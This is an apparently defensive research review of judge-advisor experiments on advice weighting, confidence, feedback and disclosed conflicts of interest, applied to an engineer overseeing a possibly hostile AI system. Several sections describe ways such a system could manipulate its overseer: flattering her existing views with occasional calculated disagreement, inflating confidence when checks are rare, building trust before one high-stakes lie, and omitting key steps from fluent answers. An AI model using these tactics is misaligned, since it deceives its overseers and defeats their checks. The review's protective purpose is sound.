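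This result is more consistent with the other experiments than it seems. The advice agreed with known odds rather than with an opinion the participant had formed herself, and she had only one round to notice. Bregolin and colleagues cite a trial by Schoar and Sun in which people rated financial advice more highly when it matched their own views about the best investment strategy.

### How this helps an advisor that flatters

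An advisor that knows the judge's opinion can agree with it without knowing the right answer. Jaquiery and Yeung warn that people will trust an advisor too much if it tailors its advice to what they already believe, or if it shares their biases.

If the engineer gets no feedback, a hostile system can earn her trust more easily by endorsing whatever she already thinks than by giving her ten true answers. She gains nothing, and on the 30% of questions where she is wrong, it confirms her mistakes. If she counts every agreement as a right answer, her formula still puts the system's accuracy at 92% after ten questions. When it disagrees with her on the eleventh, she will think she has good reason to defer to it.

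She could notice that the system agrees with her too often. Even a perfect advisor would agree with her on only 70% of questions in the long run, because she is wrong on the rest. If a system agrees with her 95% of the time, either she is much better than she thinks or its answers aren't independent of hers. A careful flatterer would therefore disagree now and then, preferably on questions where she is unsure. Jaquiery and Yeung suggest that their participants may have been suspicious when the agreeable advisor endorsed answers they had little confidence in.

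Hiding her first estimate also makes it harder for the system to flatter her, although the system may infer her view from earlier conversations. Checking some of its advice against the truth should help too, since people's preference for agreeable advisors largely disappeared when they had feedback. It is hard to predict how vulnerable she is without these precautions, because people differed so much when they had to choose between agreement and accuracy.

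### Honest advice from AI systems

Most of this evidence concerns advice from people or from computers posing as people. Early studies conflicted on whether people treat advice from algorithms differently. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lost more trust in an algorithm than in a human after seeing either make the same forecasting mistake, an effect that became known as algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg and colleagues reported algorithm appreciation, in which people gave more weight to advice from algorithms than to advice from other people. Later work suggested that aversion is stronger when a question seems subjective.

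The weight people gave to advice varied widely. Pálfi and colleagues report weights of 0.35 to 0.45 in several of Logg's experiments, but only 0.15 to 0.30 among national security professionals, even on questions outside their field.

Pálfi and colleagues asked 157 British general practitioners to estimate the risk of bowel cancer in 20 imaginary patients. After each estimate, the doctors saw the figure from a real risk calculator and could revise theirs. They gave the calculator's figure an average weight of 0.54, one of the highest in the literature. Half of them had read how the calculator worked and that it distinguished patients with cancer from those without about 90% of the time, but this made no clear difference to how much they revised their estimates.

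The doctors' responses varied widely around the average. They ignored the calculator in 29% of cases, adopted its figure in 27%, and ended up near the midpoint between their own estimate and the calculator's in only 12%. An adversarial calculator would have had complete control over the final estimate in the 27% of cases where they adopted its figure. Large disagreements reduced the calculator's influence only a little. Each extra point of disagreement moved the doctors' estimates by about 0.78 points when the disagreement was small, and by somewhat less as it grew.

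*Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) compared advice from a chatbot with advice from people. Students in Osaka read 30 news articles and estimated what percentage of each had been written by a human rather than an AI system. They then saw an estimate from either ChatGPT (running GPT-4) or another person, and answered again. Accuracy here is 100 minus the average error in percentage points, and someone who always answered 50 would have scored 60.

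| Source of advice | Year of experiment | Accuracy of advice | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2023–2024 | 72.1 | 0.59 |
| Other students | 2023–2024 | 71.9 | 0.33 |
| ChatGPT | 2025 | 72.2 | 0.51 |
| Students from the earlier sessions | 2025 | 71.6 | 0.32 |
| Linguistics experts | 2025 | 69.2 | 0.55 |

The students scored about 70 on their own, so all these sources were roughly as good as their own judgment. If the errors were independent, a weight near 0.50 would have suited every source. Students came close to that with ChatGPT and the experts but gave each other's advice far too little weight. In 2025 they gave the experts the most weight, although the experts' advice was the least accurate, perhaps because Fu and Hanaki hadn't paid the experts for accuracy, which the students didn't know.

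Bailey and colleagues found the same pattern with human advisors. People seem to treat a chatbot as a fairly well-qualified source and to weight its advice according to what they currently believe about AI. Students gave ChatGPT's advice less weight in the second set of sessions than in the first, although it was about as accurate. The students in 2025 used ChatGPT more often, but so much else had changed that the cause is unclear. Fu and Hanaki cite a 2025 study by Zheng and colleagues that found no general tendency to rely more on AI than on other people when estimating numbers.

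Love and colleagues studied how people combined a computer's recommendations with their own estimates. They didn't tell participants where the recommendations came from, though most had probably guessed. The most common strategy was simple averaging, in which a person moves their estimate the same fraction of the way toward the recommendation, however far apart the two are. This strategy best described 63 of the 89 participants in the first phase and 50 in the last. Only 10 people in the first phase and 17 in the last gave distant recommendations proportionally less weight, and nobody did so in both phases. Some people gave distant recommendations more weight, as if they doubted themselves.

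Earlier studies found conflicting effects of distance, and Love and colleagues suggest that this is because those studies pooled people who used different strategies. Feedback after every trial may also have encouraged their participants to settle on a single strategy.

### Where honest advisors are a poor guide

If a judge always moves the same fraction of the way toward the advice, an advisor can move the judge further by exaggerating. But the recommendations in Love and colleagues' study never fell more than 10 points from the truth, so the results don't show how far an advisor could exaggerate before people stopped following it. Finding that limit would require absurd advice, which honest advisors rarely give.

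Truncating negative weights to zero could also hide an important reaction to suspected lies. Bailey and colleagues say truncation is seldom a serious problem, because most final estimates fall between the first estimate and the advice. But a judge who thinks her advisor wants her estimate to be too high might deliberately lower it, and after truncation she would look the same as a judge who ignored the advice.

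Bailey and colleagues note that few studies measured how trustworthy the judge thought the advisor was, so we can't tell from the average weight of 0.39 how much of the discounting came from suspicion, or how people would react to a warning that the advisor might be hostile. Judges also had few chances to question an advisor or watch how it behaved. They interacted with the advisor through a computer in 111 of the 129 samples and met face to face in only two.

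Advice can also affect a judge in a way that the weight of advice doesn't measure. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) reports three experiments on whether advice on one question improved people's first estimates on later ones. In one, students estimated the distances between European capitals with advice from one advisor, advice from a series of advisors, or no advice. Together, the experiments indicated that people learned from advice, especially when it was good, even without being told how accurate the advisor was.

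Researchers had overlooked this benefit of an honest advisor, but the same effect could be dangerous if the advisor is hostile. Suppose the system keeps giving the engineer figures that are too high, and her own first estimate for a line of this kind drifts from 100 megawatts to 120. When the system then recommends 140, she moves 30% of the way towards it, as she always has, and settles on 126. Her weight of advice is still 0.30, but she ends up 26 megawatts above her original judgement, rather than the 12 she would have moved without the drift.

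## Experiments on advisors' confidence

An advisor can give the judge a confidence level along with an answer. If the engineer's system recommends 140 megawatts with 95% confidence, and she knows the system is honest, she has good reason to give that figure more weight than one recommended with 60% confidence. But a hostile system can report 95% confidence in any answer. Most experiments on confidence use advisors with no motive to mislead. In several of them, however, the researchers set the advisor's stated confidence without regard to its accuracy, much as a bluffing advisor would.

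### The confidence heuristic

People tend to take confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, called this the confidence heuristic. In three experiments, college students evaluated two fictional financial advisors who judged how likely stocks were to rise. One advisor's probabilities were reasonably accurate and the other's were too extreme. Students tended to prefer the extreme advisor. That advisor's confidence made them think the advisor knew more, and also affected how many correct calls they thought the advisor had made.

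The two advisors in *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) were right equally often, because they always agreed on whether a stock would rise. The extreme advisor added 15 percentage points to the other's forecasts, saying 80% where the other said 65%. Sah, Moore and MacCoun suggest that the extreme advisor may have looked better to students who judged the advisors one stock at a time.

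Some arithmetic supports this. Suppose a stock has a 65% chance of rising, and each forecast is penalized by the square of its distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the stock rises and 0 if it falls. When the stock rises, the extreme advisor's penalty is 0.04 and the moderate one's is 0.12. When it falls, the penalties are 0.64 and 0.42. The extreme advisor therefore has the lower penalty 65% of the time, although its average penalty is higher (0.25 against 0.23).

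In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that reflective thinkers rate moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself involves little uncertainty.

### When the judge learns of a mistake

Confidence can make an advisor less credible once people learn that the advisor was wrong. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) asked people to compare witnesses to a car accident. According to the magazine The Psychologist, people at first believed the confident witness more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney later explained that people presume confidence is justified until they get evidence about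 whether it is.

Sah and colleagues tested this by asking 184 people to guess strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. They told participants that their advisor had seen the whole body. The advisor gave a ten-pound range and stated a confidence of either about 95% or about 30%. The advisor was either right about all of the first five people or wrong about all of them, and participants learned the true weight each time.

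Afterwards, participants rated the accurate advisor's credibility at 4.00 out of 5 if it had been confident and 3.67 if it had not. Confidence had the opposite effect for the inaccurate advisor, lowering its rating from 2.84 to 2.23. This reaction is sensible, because a calibrated advisor that claims 95% confidence should make five mistakes in a row only about three times in ten million, compared with 17% of the time for one that claims 30%.

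Participants rated an advisor that had been confidently wrong lower than a hesitant one that had made the same mistakes, but they didn't clearly follow its advice less. They gave accurate advisors a weight of 0.84 and inaccurate ones 0.54, and the advisor's confidence made no clear difference to either figure. The evidence that overconfidence hurts an advisor is therefore stronger for people's ratings than for their use of its advice.

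Holding confident mistakes against someone also seems to take mental effort. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults judged two witnesses who disagreed about which boy had hit a ball through a window (procedure described in Birch, Severson and Baimel, 2020, *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue*). Both witnesses were sure of the culprit, but one was also sure that the ball was red, while the other thought it was "maybe" blue. When the adults learned that the ball was white, they switched their support to the witness who had been unsure about it. In a follow-up, adults under extra mental load kept believing the witness who had been certain about both. An overseer who watches several AI systems at once may do the same.

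### When nobody checks

In a second experiment, with 377 people and five photographs each, Sah and colleagues varied whether participants could find out how accurate their advisor was. Some learned it for free after each answer, and some never learned it. Others could buy the information for one lottery ticket per photograph, and could earn at most two tickets on each photograph. The table shows the average weight participants gave the advice.

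| Feedback on the advisor | Confident advisor | Unconfident advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance, but the other two are clear. Without feedback, people almost entirely adopted confident advice, whether it was right or wrong. Yet they rated confident advisors only slightly higher for credibility (3.54 against 3.20).

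When feedback was for sale, people with a confident advisor bought it 0.63 times on average, and those with an unconfident one 1.58 times. Confidence thus gave the advisor more influence and made people less likely to check the advice. People who never bought feedback gave confident advice a weight of 0.83 and unconfident advice 0.42. Among those who did buy it, confidence made no difference to the weight they gave the advice, although they may have been more careful to begin with.

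Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, compared confidence expressed in words with confidence expressed in other ways. Meikle told Harvard Business Review that candidates who expressed overconfidence nonverbally remained the most trusted choice even after their overconfidence was revealed. A likely reason is that a confident manner, unlike a stated 95%, contains no definite claim that could prove false. For an AI system that communicates in text, the nearest equivalent is probably smooth, assured prose with no probability attached.

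### Average confidence, calibration and sensitivity

In this research, "calibration" can refer to more than one property of an advisor's confidence. Average confidence is how sure the advisor says it is on average. An advisor is calibrated if it is right 90% of the time when it says it is 90% sure, 60% of the time when it says 60%, and so on. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, whatever numbers it uses.

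Suppose the engineer asks a system 100 yes-or-no questions. It gets 45 out of 50 right on equipment it knows and 25 out of 50 right on equipment it doesn't. She is right 70% of the time on both, and she can't tell which equipment the system knows. If she takes its confidence literally, she follows it whenever it claims to be more than 70% sure. The table shows how many questions she gets right this way, and how many she could get right if she knew how often the system is right at each level of confidence.

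| System | Confidence on familiar equipment | Confidence on unfamiliar equipment | Right if taken literally | Right if understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says the same | 70% | 70% | 70 | 70 |
| Calibrated and sensitive | 90% | 50% | 80 | 80 |
| Overconfident but sensitive | 99% | 90% | 70 | 80 |
| Reversed | 50% | 90% | 60 | 80 |

The first system is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help her. The overconfident system is badly calibrated, but it could be as useful as the best one once she learns that it is right only half the time when it reports 90% confidence. The reversed system would pass a check that compares average confidence with accuracy, because both are 70%.

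Sah and colleagues' advisors were always confident or always unconfident, so their experiments tested reactions to the level of confidence and couldn't test sensitivity.

### What an ideal judge would do with confidence

Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, varied these properties separately. Their 89 participants watched a cloud of dots, some of which moved together, then estimated the direction of that movement and stated their confidence. They then saw an artificial adviser's estimate and confidence, answered again, and learned the true direction. An answer within 10 degrees of it counted as correct.

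Each participant answered 54 questions with each of seven advisers. One adviser matched the participant's accuracy, average confidence and sensitivity, which is how closely confidence tracks accuracy. The other six each differed from the participant in one of these respects. Two differed by 20 points in accuracy, one higher and one lower, and two differed by the same amounts in average confidence. Of the last two, one had confidence that closely tracked its accuracy, and the other had confidence unrelated to its accuracy.

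The researchers also built a statistical model of an ideal judge with the same information as the participant. The table compares the participant with this ideal judge. The fractions are approximate and come from their regression estimates.

| Property of the adviser | Ideal judge | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Gives a more accurate adviser more weight | Adjusted a third as much |
| Average confidence | Disregards it if accuracy is the same | Gave more confident advisers more weight |
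| Confidence on this question | Gives more weight when it is high for this adviser | Adjusted 70% as much |
| Metacognitive sensitivity | Responds more to confidence that predicts accuracy | Adjusted a third as much |

The second row matters most for hostile advice, because an advisor can report higher confidence without being any better at the task. An extra 20 points of average confidence raised the weight participants gave an advisor by about 0.06, almost exactly as much as an extra 20 points of accuracy.

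Participants also gave advice too little weight overall. They gave it 0.36 on average, when weighting it equally with their own judgments would have been about right. Advice still raised their accuracy from 42% to 51%. With the more accurate adviser, the ideal judge would have scored 12 points higher than participants did, and participants would have scored 6 points higher by copying the adviser's answers. The overconfident adviser did little harm, probably because the undeserved extra weight participants gave it brought them closer to equal weighting.

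In a second experiment, Zonca and colleagues told participants their own accuracy, average confidence and sensitivity, as well as those of each adviser. This hardly helped, as the average weight was 0.35 and participants fell short in much the same ways. In the first experiment, they had not noticed that one adviser's confidence tracked its accuracy and the other's did not. In the second, they could tell the two advisers apart but still didn't make enough use of the difference.

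People made nearly ideal use of their own confidence and far too little use of the advisor's. With an honest advisor, this wastes information, but it might give some protection against an advisor that expresses its highest confidence only when lying. Participants probably weren't guarding against lies, though, because the researchers had told them that the advisors were artificial and performed consistently.

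### Learning what an AI system's confidence means

Zonca and colleagues' advisers were overconfident or underconfident by at most 20 points relative to the participant. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to interpret much more misleading confidence, including confidence that is higher when the adviser is less likely to be right.

The 200 participants watched coloured dots for one second. They then saw an AI system's answer about which colour was more common, along with its confidence, and judged whether the answer was right. The colours were equally common, so participants could do well only by learning what the system's confidence meant. The system was right half the time. After each of 50 questions, participants learned whether their judgment was correct and earned a cent if it was. Someone who understood the system's confidence perfectly would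 have scored 97%.

| Type of confidence | When the system was usually right | Score on first ten questions | Score on last ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for overconfidence, accepting 62% of the overconfident system's wrong answers in the first ten questions but only 19% in the last ten. The reversed signal was much harder to correct for. In that group, 44% of people scored no better than 60% over the last 20 questions, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. Most of these low scorers had more or less stopped using confidence, rather than continuing to trust high confidence.

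Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula. If the system reports confidence c, the person thinks it is right with probability v, where

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is baseline trust and w is how strongly the person responds to differences in confidence. Someone who takes confidence at face value has b = 0 and w = 1, and someone who has learned that higher confidence means lower accuracy has a negative w. Both numbers change after each answer, in proportion to how surprising it was. At the start, participants treated a stated confidence of 50% as a 65% chance of being right. By the end, those with the overconfident system treated it as about a 13% chance.

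### If the advisor changes the signal on purpose

In this experiment the signal meant the same thing throughout, but a hostile advisor could let the engineer learn what its confidence means and then change that meaning.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how long people would take to adjust if an informative confidence signal were reversed. Participants' w started at about 0.6 and rose to about 2.8 after 50 questions with an informative signal. Suppose the system then reports 73% confidence when it is wrong and 27% when it is right, and is still right half the time. If b stays at zero, w takes about three and a half times as long to fall to zero from 2.8 as it would have from 0.6. That is about 12 questions instead of 3 at the learning rates of the people who mastered the reversed signal, and more than 100 at the rates of those who didn't. Until w reaches zero, people would do better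 to ignore the signal than to use it as they do. Nobody has tested these figures on people in this experiment's setting, and someone who noticed the switch might react faster than the formula predicts.

A lasting reversal is also a clumsy strategy, because feedback eventually exposes it. The system could instead keep its confidence informative on ordinary questions and claim 95% confidence in a single lie when the stakes are high. Feedback would come too late to help the engineer with that question. Li and Steyvers gave immediate feedback on every question, with a signal so clear that it was nearly always decisive, whereas an overseer would usually have much less to learn from.

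### Advice that makes the judge surer of herself

The judge's own confidence also affects how much weight advice gets. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, asked people to guess the number of coins in a photographed glass. Those who were surer of their estimates gave advice less weight. When the researchers blurred the photographs, people became less confident and the weight of advice rose from 0.36 to 0.45.

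Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, found that advice can raise people's confidence in themselves and in the AI system at the same time, so an advisor that boosts the judge's confidence will not necessarily lose influence. Participants planned events such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. In the first study, 200 people could ask for a plan written by ChatGPT. In the second, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people received advice, so the advice itself caused the increase in both kinds of confidence.

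The researchers had removed an important step from each of ChatGPT's plans. People who chose to get advice or relied on it wrote more detailed plans, probably because ChatGPT's were long, but they didn't check them thoroughly and missed key information. At least in the first study, the instructions had warned them that such systems make mistakes and suggested checking anything important, and the most complete plan for each event won $10.

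A long answer can therefore look complete when it isn't, and leave its reader feeling more capable. A hostile system could exploit this to do harm by leaving something out. It wouldn't need to make a false statement or claim any particular confidence, so the engineer would see no confident mistake that would lower their trust in it.

There is less evidence about fluent wording. Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz (2026), in *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, warn that people may assume advice is correct because the AI system presents it well. They gave 24 workplace scenarios with AI advice, some of it wrong, to 780 employees in Türkiye. People who did better on a reasoning test were better at detecting the AI's errors, but the researchers did not find several relationships they had predicted for the AI's confidence, including one about resisting confidently wrong advice. This is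 only weak evidence that confidence is harmless, because each scenario came with a fixed level of confidence and the researchers couldn't separate its effect from those of the scenario's other features.

### Making false confidence costly

A hostile advisor can display confidence for free unless someone checks its answers and makes it pay for being confidently wrong. The squared penalty from the stock example is one way to do this. Suppose the engineer checks a fraction q of the system's answers and charges it the penalty on those. Suppose also that extra confidence gains the system influence, worth k for each unit of confidence from 0 to 1. If its answer has a chance r of being right, the confidence that serves it best is

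r + k / (2q)

or 100%, if the formula gives more than that. Take k = 0.1 and an answer that is 60% likely to be right. If she checks everything, the system claims 65%. If she checks a quarter of its answers, it claims 80%. If she checks one in eight, it claims to be certain of this answer and of every answer that is more likely to be right, so she can no longer tell them apart. As long as the claims stay below 100%, she could in principle subtract the exaggeration, much as Li and Steyvers' participants learned to do.

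This assumes that she checks answers without regard to confidence, but Sah and colleagues' participants checked confident advisors less. That habit further reduces an advisor's risk in claiming high confidence. She would do better to choose which answers to check before she sees the system's stated confidence, or to check high-confidence answers more often.

The penalty must also matter to the system. The threat of giving its advice less weight in future won't deter a system that has been waiting for a single large decision.

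Punishing every mistake equally would be a poor substitute for the squared penalty. An honest system that says 60% should be wrong 40% of the time, and the squared penalty allows for this because it is 0.36 for a mistake at 60% and 0.90 for one at 95%. People may not allow for honest mistakes on their own. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, people evaluated reporters who wanted to seem well informed. The evaluators struggled to learn the reporters' strategies and reacted too strongly to whether a report turned out to be right.

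If the engineer can't check any of the answers, she can rely on a claim of 95% confidence only as far as she trusts the system to be honest. A limit like Dworczak and Smolin's trust region would at least keep the system from gaining more influence by claiming 99% instead.

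## Experiments with human advisors who had reason to mislead

Most advisors in the experiments on reputation and confidence had no reason to want the judge to be wrong. Other researchers have warned judges that an advisor might mislead them, or paid advisors when the judge made a mistake.

### The cost of suspecting good advice

Two experiments in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* tested whether people treat the same advice differently when they have heard that its source might lie. Participants placed a marker covering 11 years on a timeline to show when a historical event happened. They then saw an advisor's marker, rated the advice as honest, possibly deceptive or deceptive, and answered again. Jaquiery told them that one advisor would give the best advice it could, and that the other "might sometimes try to direct you away from the correct answer". In fact, a computer produced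 both advisors' answers in the same way, and neither ever lied.

In the second experiment, participants saw a new advisor on every question. They were told that all the advisors in one group would try to help and that some in the other group might sometimes mislead them. The table shows the average weight participants gave the advice.

| Advice | Same advisor throughout | New advisor each time |
|---|---|---|
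| Rated deceptive | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Rated possibly deceptive | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Rated honest | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Rated honest, from the trusted source | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Rated honest, from the suspected source | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The suspected source lost influence because participants called its advice deceptive more often and gave it less weight even when they called it honest. Giving less weight to advice that seems honest isn't necessarily a mistake. A good lie also seems honest, so someone who has heard that a source sometimes lies should give all its advice a little less weight.

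But since nobody lied in these experiments, caution could only hurt. Advice from the trusted source reduced participants' average error by 9.7 years in the first experiment and 5.0 in the second. Advice of the same quality from the suspected source reduced it by 6.2 and 3.3 years. Suspicion therefore seems to have reduced the benefit by about a third both times, although either difference could be due to chance.

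Participants were also more likely to call advice deceptive when it was far from their own first estimate, especially if it came from the suspected source. A large gap usually meant that the participant was wrong, because participants missed by 19 years on average in the first experiment and 15 in the second, while the advice missed by 8 or 9. Suspecting distant advice is sensible for people whose own estimates are good. By Bednarik and Schultze's formula, the best weights on the advice were roughly 0.85 and 0.74, higher than participants gave even to honest-looking advice from the source they trusted.

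The samples were small. The first experiment had 17 usable participants, who answered about six questions with each advisor, but an earlier study with the same design gave the same result. The second had 46 participants after Jaquiery excluded 25 others. Its comparison of 0.55 with 0.44 fell just short of the standard of evidence Jaquiery had set in advance. Asking people to rate the honesty of every answer may have made them look for lies more than they usually would.

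Jaquiery's simulations had suggested that discounting advice could be worthwhile even if the advice is rarely misleading. These experiments show that people discount advice more when they expect to be misled. They don't show how well this protects people, because the advice contained no lies.

### When the advisor's motives change

In *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*, Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues (2014) gave advisors a real reason to mislead at some points in the game but not others. In each of 16 pairs of men, a player and an advisor sat facing each other. In each of 192 rounds, the player bet on blue or green after seeing a pie chart of the true odds, which gave one colour a 55 to 75% chance of winning. The advisor had a private tip that was right 80% of the time, and he held up a blue or green card to recommend a bet.

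The player gained a point for each correct bet and lost one for each mistake. He earned a bonus if he finished with more than 65 points and a larger one above 115. The advisor earned his largest bonus if the player finished with 35 to 50 points, and a smaller one if the player finished with 95 to 110. The advisor therefore had a reason to help at first, to mislead the player once the score reached 35, and to help again if the score passed 50. The player knew that the advisor had his own incentives and that his intentions might change, but not what the incentives were.

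Nine of the 16 advisors roughly followed this plan, and their advice was right 74% of the time. Four decided to help throughout, and their advice was right 85% of the time. The other three tried to confuse the player from the start. Their advice was right 56% of the time, and they were the only advisors to earn the largest bonus.

Those three had found the strategy that Dworczak and Smolin call jamming, in which the advice is right about half the time and therefore useless. Their players sensibly gave the advice little weight and relied on the pie chart. A player who always bet on the more likely colour would have been right about 65% of the time and earned about 58 points. One who finished with 35 to 50 points was right only 59 to 63% of the time, so even modest attention to useless advice may have lowered his score.

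### Learning how fast someone changes

To find out how the players learned, Diaconescu and colleagues compared 12 mathematical models of their choices. The simplest kind of learner updates her estimate of an advisor's reliability like this:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (result − old estimate)

The result is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose the engineer thinks her system's advice is 90% likely to be right, and it turns out to be wrong. Her estimate falls to about 86% with a learning rate of 0.05, and to 63% with a rate of 0.30. A low rate suits a steady advisor, whose occasional wrong answer is probably an honest mistake, while a high rate suits one who may have recently changed sides.

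The model that best explained the players' choices, the hierarchical Gaussian filter, has three levels, at which the player estimates whether this piece of advice is right, how helpful the advisor currently tends to be, and how quickly that tendency is changing. If the advisor seems changeable, the player learns faster from each result and gives old evidence less weight, whereas a simple learner has to use one learning rate for everything. The players also acted less consistently on their own estimates of the advice when the advisor's intentions seemed unstable.

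This improves on the engineer's earlier formula, which gave the first of ten right answers as much weight as the last. But the model can adjust to a change only after it shows up in the results, so an advisor who builds a reputation in order to exploit it on one large decision would look steady until he lied. Diaconescu and colleagues' players had an easier problem, because every round was worth one point and they had many rounds to notice a change.

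The model also leaves out some reasoning a clever player might do, such as working out what the advisor wants or what the advisor expects him to do next. Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge this gap. It matters less for the seven players whose advisors kept to one strategy throughout, since those players had little to gain from such reasoning.

The same pairs also played a version in which the advisor couldn't mislead the player on purpose. He wore a blindfold and drew his card from one of six decks, each right either 80% or 20% of the time. The player could see which deck the card came from, so he could have learned to follow the good decks and bet against the bad ones. Players were right 64% of the time, compared with 73% in the main game. When they combined the advice with the pie chart, they gave the advice 28% of the weight, compared with 39% in the main game.

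Diaconescu and colleagues conclude that people rely more on advice, and do better with it, when someone gives it intentionally. That may be true, but the tasks also differed, since players had to keep track of six decks in one and one person in the other. Players would have got about the same 64% by using the pie chart alone, so they seem to have gained almost nothing from the cards.

### How well the task measures a person

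Later researchers replaced the live advisor with recordings of advisors from earlier games. Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024), in *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, had 39 people play twice, two weeks apart. They measured how well each person's two results agreed, where 1 means perfect agreement and values near 0 mean that knowing one result barely helps predict the other. Agreement was 0.61 for accuracy but below 0.50 for most of the other measures.

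The least stable measure was how strongly a person's sense of the advisor's changeability affected their learning, an effect central to the model. Its stability score was 0.04, or 0.40 without a few unusually influential participants. Part of the problem lies in the model, which recovered this measure poorly when Karvelis and colleagues simulated players whose true values they knew.

On average, though, people rated the advisor as more helpful when he really was. The task can therefore show how people in general respond to changing motives, but a company shouldn't use it to pick out the employees who are best at noticing those changes. Participants also followed more advice in the second session without becoming more accurate. Karvelis and colleagues suggest that some participants suspected the experimenters of deceiving them in the first session and were less suspicious in the second.

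Charlton, Hauke and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Dynamics of Social Cognition*, recorded the brain activity of 43 people over 170 rounds. In the model that best described their choices, a person's sense of how changeable the advisor is drifts back towards a personal baseline, whatever the advisor does. If this is right, a judge may become more or less wary without any new evidence. Participants again gave the advice less weight than the pie chart, 43% against 57%.

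The brain recordings partly matched the order of steps in the model. The response to surprising advice peaked 445 milliseconds after the result, and the response to surprise about the advisor's changeability peaked at 535 milliseconds. However, a signal that should have come last according to the model appeared at about 320 milliseconds, before either peak.

Neither study can show whether people distinguish an honest mistake from a change of motive. Charlton and colleagues explain that the recordings came from real advisors, whose slips and changes of strategy were mixed together, so the researchers couldn't vary one without the other. Both studies also drew their participants from the same larger project in Basel, so they support each other less than studies with separate samples would.

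### When the judge learns what the advisor stands to gain

The players in these games knew that the advisor had hidden incentives. Requiring advisors to disclose their incentives can make matters worse, as Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* when they asked students to estimate the value of coins in a jar. Yet almost every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency*.

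Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, which has the same title as the paper, gives the fullest account of the experiment. Each of the 147 students acted as either an advisor or a judge. The six jars held $18.16 on average. Advisors examined them closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Judges read an advisor's suggested value for each jar, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Judges always earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisors also earned more when the judge's estimate was accurate, but others earned more when it was high.

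| What the advisor earned money for | Average advice | Exaggeration, compared with the advisor's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates, disclosed | $16.48 | less than $1 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | more than $7 |

Disclosure raised the average advice by $4, so judges who knew about the conflict of interest had to subtract an extra $4 to be as well off as judges who didn't know. Cain and colleagues found that judges generally didn't discount biased advice enough.

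Cain and colleagues give two reasons why disclosure might lead advisors to exaggerate more. One is strategic, since an advisor who expects the judge to discount the advice can compensate by giving a higher estimate, just as the system that wanted the engineer to settle on 130 megawatts could report 200. The other is that advisors may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which they call moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) later examined both mechanisms in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. A hostile AI system might feel no guilt, but it would have the same strategic reason to exaggerate.

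To correct for a conflict of interest, even sceptical judges need to know how far it has moved the advice, which depends on how tempting the incentive is and how honest the advisor is. A judge who wants to ignore a number may still find that it affects her estimate. Cain describes an unpublished experiment in which he and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, which was then 281 million. Before answering, the students considered a suggested figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from someone trying to make them answer too high, some that it came from someone trying to make them answer too low, and others that it was random. The suggestions strongly influenced their answers, and the warnings had no significant effect.

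### Following advice without trusting it

People may also give in to advice they have correctly recognised as biased. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports experiments in which a chooser picked one of two dice to roll for a prize. In the first experiment, die A offered better prizes, including a $20 voucher where die B had a chocolate bar, and 98% of people in an earlier test preferred die A. The chooser could see both lists of prizes, so she didn't need an advisor to tell her which die was better.

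Some advisors had a conflict of interest because they got a roll of their own only if the chooser picked die B. In half of the conditions with this conflict, the researchers had the advisor disclose it by writing that he would get nothing if the chooser picked die A. The advisor then handed the chooser his recommendation and watched her decide. The table shows how often choosers picked the worse die.

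| Experiment | No disclosure | Advisor discloses | Someone else discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 76% | not tested |
| Larger prizes | 30% | 75% | not tested |
| Source of disclosure | not tested | 75% | 53% |

When advisors had no conflict of interest, only 7% of choosers picked die B. Among choosers whose advisors recommended die B in the first experiment, disclosing the conflict lowered trust from 3.35 to 2.86 on a five-point scale but made them more uncomfortable about refusing. Sah and colleagues compare this to meeting a beggar in the street, where saying no becomes awkward once both people know what one of them wants. The choosers didn't seem to be rewarding honesty, since they didn't rate advisors who disclosed as more honest, and in the first experiment they were less pleased with their choices.

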